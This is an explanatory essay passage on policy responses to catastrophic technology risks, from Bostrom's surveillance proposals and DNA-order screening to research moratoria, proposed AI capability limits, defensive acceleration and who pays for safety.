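Once almost anyone could attack, the police would have to catch people before they acted. Bostrom imagines a system called the High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to AI programs that look for suspicious activity. When the programs find some, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police team. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. For today's population, that is about $1.2 trillion a year. He thinks savings on ordinary crime might more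 than cover the cost.

Reliability would probably be a bigger obstacle than money. If one person in a million would use the weapon, the world contains about 8,300 such people. A surveillance system that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss about eight. To have a 95% chance of stopping them all, its chance of missing each one could be no more than about 1 in 160,000. Civilization could survive eight attacks that each destroyed a city, but not eight that each killed billions. Surveillance is therefore least dependable against the deadliest weapons, which are also the strongest reason to use it.

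The police would also arrest many innocent people. Bostrom mentions the possibility of locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city, which could mean imprisoning up to 99 harmless people for each real attacker. He thinks the public would probably support this after a few great cities had been destroyed.

Starting to build a surveillance system after a dangerous discovery is published might be too late, because the system would take many years to build, while a blogger might need only days to work out how to misuse the result. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to switch it on. But he adds that a careful project begun in calm times might be safer than one that frightened governments built hastily in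 a crisis.

### Restraining governments

Domestic surveillance does little to restrain governments themselves. If striking first would win a nuclear war, a government with perfect control over its citizens would be no less tempted to strike. Such control could even make matters worse, since, as Bostrom points out, the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's power to tax, conscript and persuade its people.

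Bostrom considers a global authority strong enough to stop any country from using a catastrophic weapon. It could order governments to dismantle their nuclear arsenals and send inspectors to check, or keep some weapons itself in case anyone cheated. It might also have to make countries monitor their citizens. Bostrom argues that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, other countries would have good reason to complain about a state that refused to monitor its citizens on privacy grounds. The authority needn't be democratic or even international, since a single dominant superpower could also enforce these rules.

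Governments might not create such an authority in time, even if they all saw the danger. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and Bostrom estimates that eliminating most of their weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion. Yet they agreed only to limited cuts. Bostrom considers the optimistic view, that a greater danger would have produced a better agreement, "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization".

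Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down anyone who lived differently. People who knew everything was on record might stop saying anything unusual. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, no other country would be left to show that a better system was possible. Bostrom concludes that the world's possible vulnerability is one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but he doesn't judge whether it outweighs the reasons against.

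### When the remedy is the catastrophe

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global surveillance state would probably raise existential risk. Such a state could protect people only while it stayed in power, so it would have reason to crush dissent and suppress even harmless technologies that might strengthen its rivals. It would want nuclear weapons to deter revolts and AI to watch everyone, and it might look for other dangerous inventions to help it keep control.

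The essay also argues that a government with the power to solve a problem may not use it. Many governments could already tax carbon or end wasteful farm subsidies, but they don't, because powerful groups benefit from the present arrangements. A world government would face similar pressures. Bostrom writes that with "effective" global governance the problem of a catastrophic weapon becomes trivial, since the authority can forbid its use. But according to the essay, nobody knows how to make such an authority effective and keep it that way.

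Bostrom's defenders reply that he analyzes these measures without recommending them. They say he claims only that something like universal surveillance would be necessary if an invention would let almost anyone kill billions of people and no other protection worked. The essay proposes better vaccines and protective equipment instead, but if those were good enough, his claim wouldn't apply to that invention.

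This is a sound defense of his logic, but it makes the conclusion less useful as a guide to policy, because nobody can tell in advance whether there will be some other way to protect against an invention. Bostrom also writes in his own summary that a general ability to cope with such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some cases would have to be in place before the invention appeared.

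Suppose there is a 10% chance that such an invention will appear and cause devastation, and that a surveillance system would cut this to 5%. If the system also had a 5% chance of producing a permanent tyranny, and the two outcomes were equally bad, the gain and the loss would cancel out. But devastation in Bostrom's sense could leave most of humanity alive to rebuild, whereas a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about existential risk should therefore accept the system only if the chance of tyranny is very low. I don't know of any way to show that it would be low enough.

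### Narrower kinds of monitoring

Monitoring a few dangerous activities would provide some of the protection with much less of the risk. Bostrom suggests tracking key biological materials, checking the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories, and letting only a few closely watched companies make DNA to order. He adds that such measures would protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

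Some companies that make DNA to order already screen what customers request. Nielsen reports that members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, make roughly 80% of the DNA that customers order. They compare each order with a list of regulated pathogens and check who is buying. He considers this screening rudimentary, and companies outside the group don't have to follow its rules. Members also keep records of orders for at least eight years. These records reveal details of customers' research, and hackers or spies might steal them.

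A project called SecureDNA has built a prototype that uses cryptography to reduce this problem. One idea is to screen an order in encrypted form, so that the screening service never learns the sequence. Another is to keep encrypted records that a company can't routinely read. If a new pathogen appeared, an outside authority could supply a key, much as a judge issues a search warrant, so that investigators could find out who had ordered matching DNA. This would help catch the culprit, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who didn't care about getting caught.

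Nielsen calls the larger goal "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning monitoring that prevents catastrophe and is designed to protect people's freedom without relying on trust in officials. In 2026 he wrote that nobody yet knows how to achieve it. He thinks it is worth trying because societies are sliding into surveillance anyway, often with systems that police and other powerful bodies designed for themselves.

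Even modest defenses can create new dangers. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001, was a biodefense researcher for the US Army and had helped investigate the attacks. His training and access to anthrax came from a program meant to protect people from it. A list of dangerous pathogens is useful to a screening company, but it could also help an attacker choose a pathogen.

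### Halting dangerous research

Governments could also try to prevent dangerous knowledge from appearing. Walker asked Pinker and Deutsch, in the dialogue he hosted, whether it would ever be reasonable to slow or halt a technology. Pinker suggested gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Deutsch agreed that there might be an argument for a moratorium under some circumstances, but he objected that not everyone would obey it, and that bad actors "definitely" wouldn't if the research offered them a military advantage.

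That is a strong objection to relying on a moratorium to stop weapons programs, but a weaker one when the worry is accidents, because a laboratory can't leak a virus it never made. Suppose 50 laboratories each have a 0.1% chance of a disastrous leak every year, for a combined risk of about 5%. If 45 stop, the risk falls to about 0.5%. If the five that continue are each ten times as likely to have a leak as the others, the risk falls only from about 9% to 5%, which is still worthwhile. A moratorium may even hinder people who ignore it, because they often rely on methods that law-abiding scientists publish.

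Pinker offered a milder alternative, which is not to put talent and money into a dangerous line of work. He wondered whether anyone would have built an atomic bomb if there had been no war against the Nazis. Declining to invest could prevent an invention that needs a project as large as the Manhattan Project, but it would do much less to prevent one that a few people could develop with ordinary equipment.

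Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a ban on a commercially valuable technology would be very hard to enforce completely, and that with something like self-replicating machines a single breach could be fatal. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this is too dismissive of bans. Most people want locks on their house even though locks won't stop a determined burglar. Opponents of nuclear power didn't end it, but they may have prevented or long delayed some nuclear technologies by making them too expensive to develop. A ban that delays a danger by 20 years is valuable if people use the time to prepare.

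Deciding what to ban is also difficult. Bostrom advises against research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a cheaper method would make bombs easier to build. *Enlightenment Values* objects that a ban would mainly stop companies that want to make fuel for power stations, while countries such as North Korea would ignore it. Both points can be true, since North Korea might find the method easier to copy if those companies had already perfected it.

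### Limiting the pace of AI

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on November 30 that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

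Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The idea of using it came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A perplexity of ten means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

On December 4 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on it would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A model might then become far more capable without getting much better at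 predicting text.

A badly chosen limit could be worse than no limit if it made dangerous progress harder to detect. Somebody would also have to judge the safeguards. METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk but found much of its reasoning inadequate. So a company and its reviewers might easily disagree about whether it should be allowed to continue.

Deutsch's objection applies here too, because an agreement between companies wouldn't bind those that stayed out. Controlling computer chips might help. In 2024 Nielsen wrote that the Dutch company ASML had an effective monopoly on the advanced machines that print chips. People in the industry told him that its lead was surprisingly hard to copy, and he thought a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. The United States has used this monopoly to restrict China's access to the machines. Such a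 bottleneck makes the largest AI projects easier to control, but only for a short time, because each level of ability soon gets cheaper to reach. Nielsen notes that GPT-3 was huge and very expensive in 2020, but within four years many open models were far better, and some had cost relatively little to train.

### Putting defense first

If people can't stop a dangerous technology, they may still be able to develop protection against it first. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The order can matter even if people eventually invent everything. For example, he recommends better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better air filters, and advises people to be cautious about speeding up the development of machines that make DNA.

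The idea is hard to apply because sensible people can disagree about what counts as defense. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, partly because it could speed up defenses against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would agree today. His other examples include a shield against nuclear missiles, which might make a country feel safer about striking first, and methods of cooling the planet, which could reduce the harm from climate change but could also disrupt the monsoon that India's farmers depend on. Nielsen concludes that people should regularly reassess whether such projects lower the risk.

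Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes a version that also tries to keep power widely spread. He calls it d/acc, for defensive acceleration, though he says the "d" can also stand for decentralization or democracy. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes his complaint that many schemes for protecting humanity depend on "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". Buterin fears that AI and surveillance could let a board of five people rule a country.

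He argues that where defense is easier than attack, people need a powerful protector less, and freer kinds of government can thrive. His main example is Switzerland, which is easy to trade with and hard to invade. The example fits armies better than pandemics, since mountains don't stop a virus. But vaccines and clean indoor air could play a similar role, because they protect people without surveillance.

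Decentralized groups also struggle to deal with people who do harm. Buterin once advised a program that let ordinary donors influence how much money projects received. When he proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's funding as well as increase it, many of them hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a central authority find it much easier to reward good things than to punish bad ones. Defenses such as vaccines partly avoid this difficulty, but somebody still has to pay for them.

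### Who pays for safety

Companies pay for a lot of safety voluntarily. Airlines lose customers when planes crash, and Nielsen reports that deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in 50 years. Nielsen once asked a senior safety official at a major airline to name the one change he would make if he could make any. The official said he would turn the seats to face backward, which would be very slightly safer, but passengers hate it.

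Markets are much worse at providing safety when the harm appears decades later, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on people who weren't part of the sale. Protection from a pandemic or a dangerous AI has both problems. Nielsen therefore asks how a society can increase its "supply of safety", meaning everything that protects people from dangerous technology, whoever provides it.

Nielsen takes fire safety as a model. Nobody makes matches that can't burn down houses, so people have made the houses safer. By his figure, the United States was spending at least $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. That was about 1.7% of GDP, or over $900 per person, and several times the price of Bostrom's hypothetical surveillance system. Americans grumble somewhat about the fire code, but they lose far less freedom than they would under that surveillance.

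The fire code also deals with the problem that markets leave unsolved. A fireproof wall protects the neighbors as well as the owner, so owners left to themselves would build too few, and the code makes everyone contribute. But people wrote such rules after many survivable fires had shown them what to fix. A society preparing for an engineered pandemic would have to spend the money before the worst one happened.

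Nielsen repeats a half-joking observation that space in a laboratory built to contain dangerous airborne germs costs only a few times as much as ordinary property in San Francisco. He thinks a rich society could afford to make its buildings much safer if biological disasters became common or severe.

Governments can also use taxes to make companies pay for the risks they impose on others. Nielsen considers a danger tax on AI but admits that it would be very hard to set. Even for carbon dioxide, which is easy to measure, three successive American administrations put the harm from a tonne at roughly $50, under $10 and over $200. An AI tax would be harder to set because nobody can yet measure the danger hidden in a model.

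Agreements between countries can work when companies see a way to profit from them. In the 1980s DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and, after some hesitation, supported the switch because it was ready to sell them. Nielsen wonders whether the Montreal Protocol would have succeeded if DuPont had fought it. A protective technology can therefore help create political support for a ban, but AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell in place of more capable models.

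### Resilience, and whether defense can keep up

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They consider AI transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how capable AI becomes, and they urge institutional reform.

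As Wildavsky argued, resilience helps even with dangers nobody predicted. Backup power, for example, is as useful after a cyberattack as after an earthquake.

The slowness of organizations gives people time to notice problems before AI is in use everywhere. But it also slows defenses, which require hospitals to change their procedures and companies to update their software. The slowness of institutions worries Nielsen because a small group of attackers doesn't have to wait for anyone else.

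*Enlightenment Values* argues that faster progress would help, because each danger would have a shorter time to do harm before its antidote arrived. Whether this is right depends on what causes the delay. Suppose the future holds five dangerous inventions, each of which carries a 1% annual risk of catastrophe until people are protected. If inventing a defense takes five years and putting it to use takes another five, the chance of getting through all five dangers is about 61%:

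| What changes | Years of danger in total | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 61% |
| People invent and install defenses ten times as fast | 5 | 95% |
| People invent defenses ten times as fast but install them no faster | 27.5 | 76% |
| The same, but research also uncovers five more dangers | 55 | 58% |

In the last case, faster research leaves humanity slightly worse off. The numbers are invented, but they show why developing an antidote isn't enough. An attacker may need to succeed only once, in one place, while a vaccine or software patch has to reach nearly everyone. Spending on factories, distribution and emergency planning may therefore improve safety more than spending on further discoveries.

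Some dangers might allow no defense. Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin "dominant" if it would be extremely hard to defend against in any environment and with any other technology. A cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be dominant, though he finds it implausible. He worries more about a self-replicating machine or organism spreading across the planet, which he considers plausible. Something similar happened over two billion years ago, when microbes oxygenated the atmosphere.

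Vaccines, fire codes and spare hospital beds would be useless against a dominant recipe. The only protection would be to avoid developing it, perhaps by giving up a whole branch of research. Scientists would have to recognize the danger before they knew enough to create it, then persuade everyone else to stop without explaining exactly what they had found.
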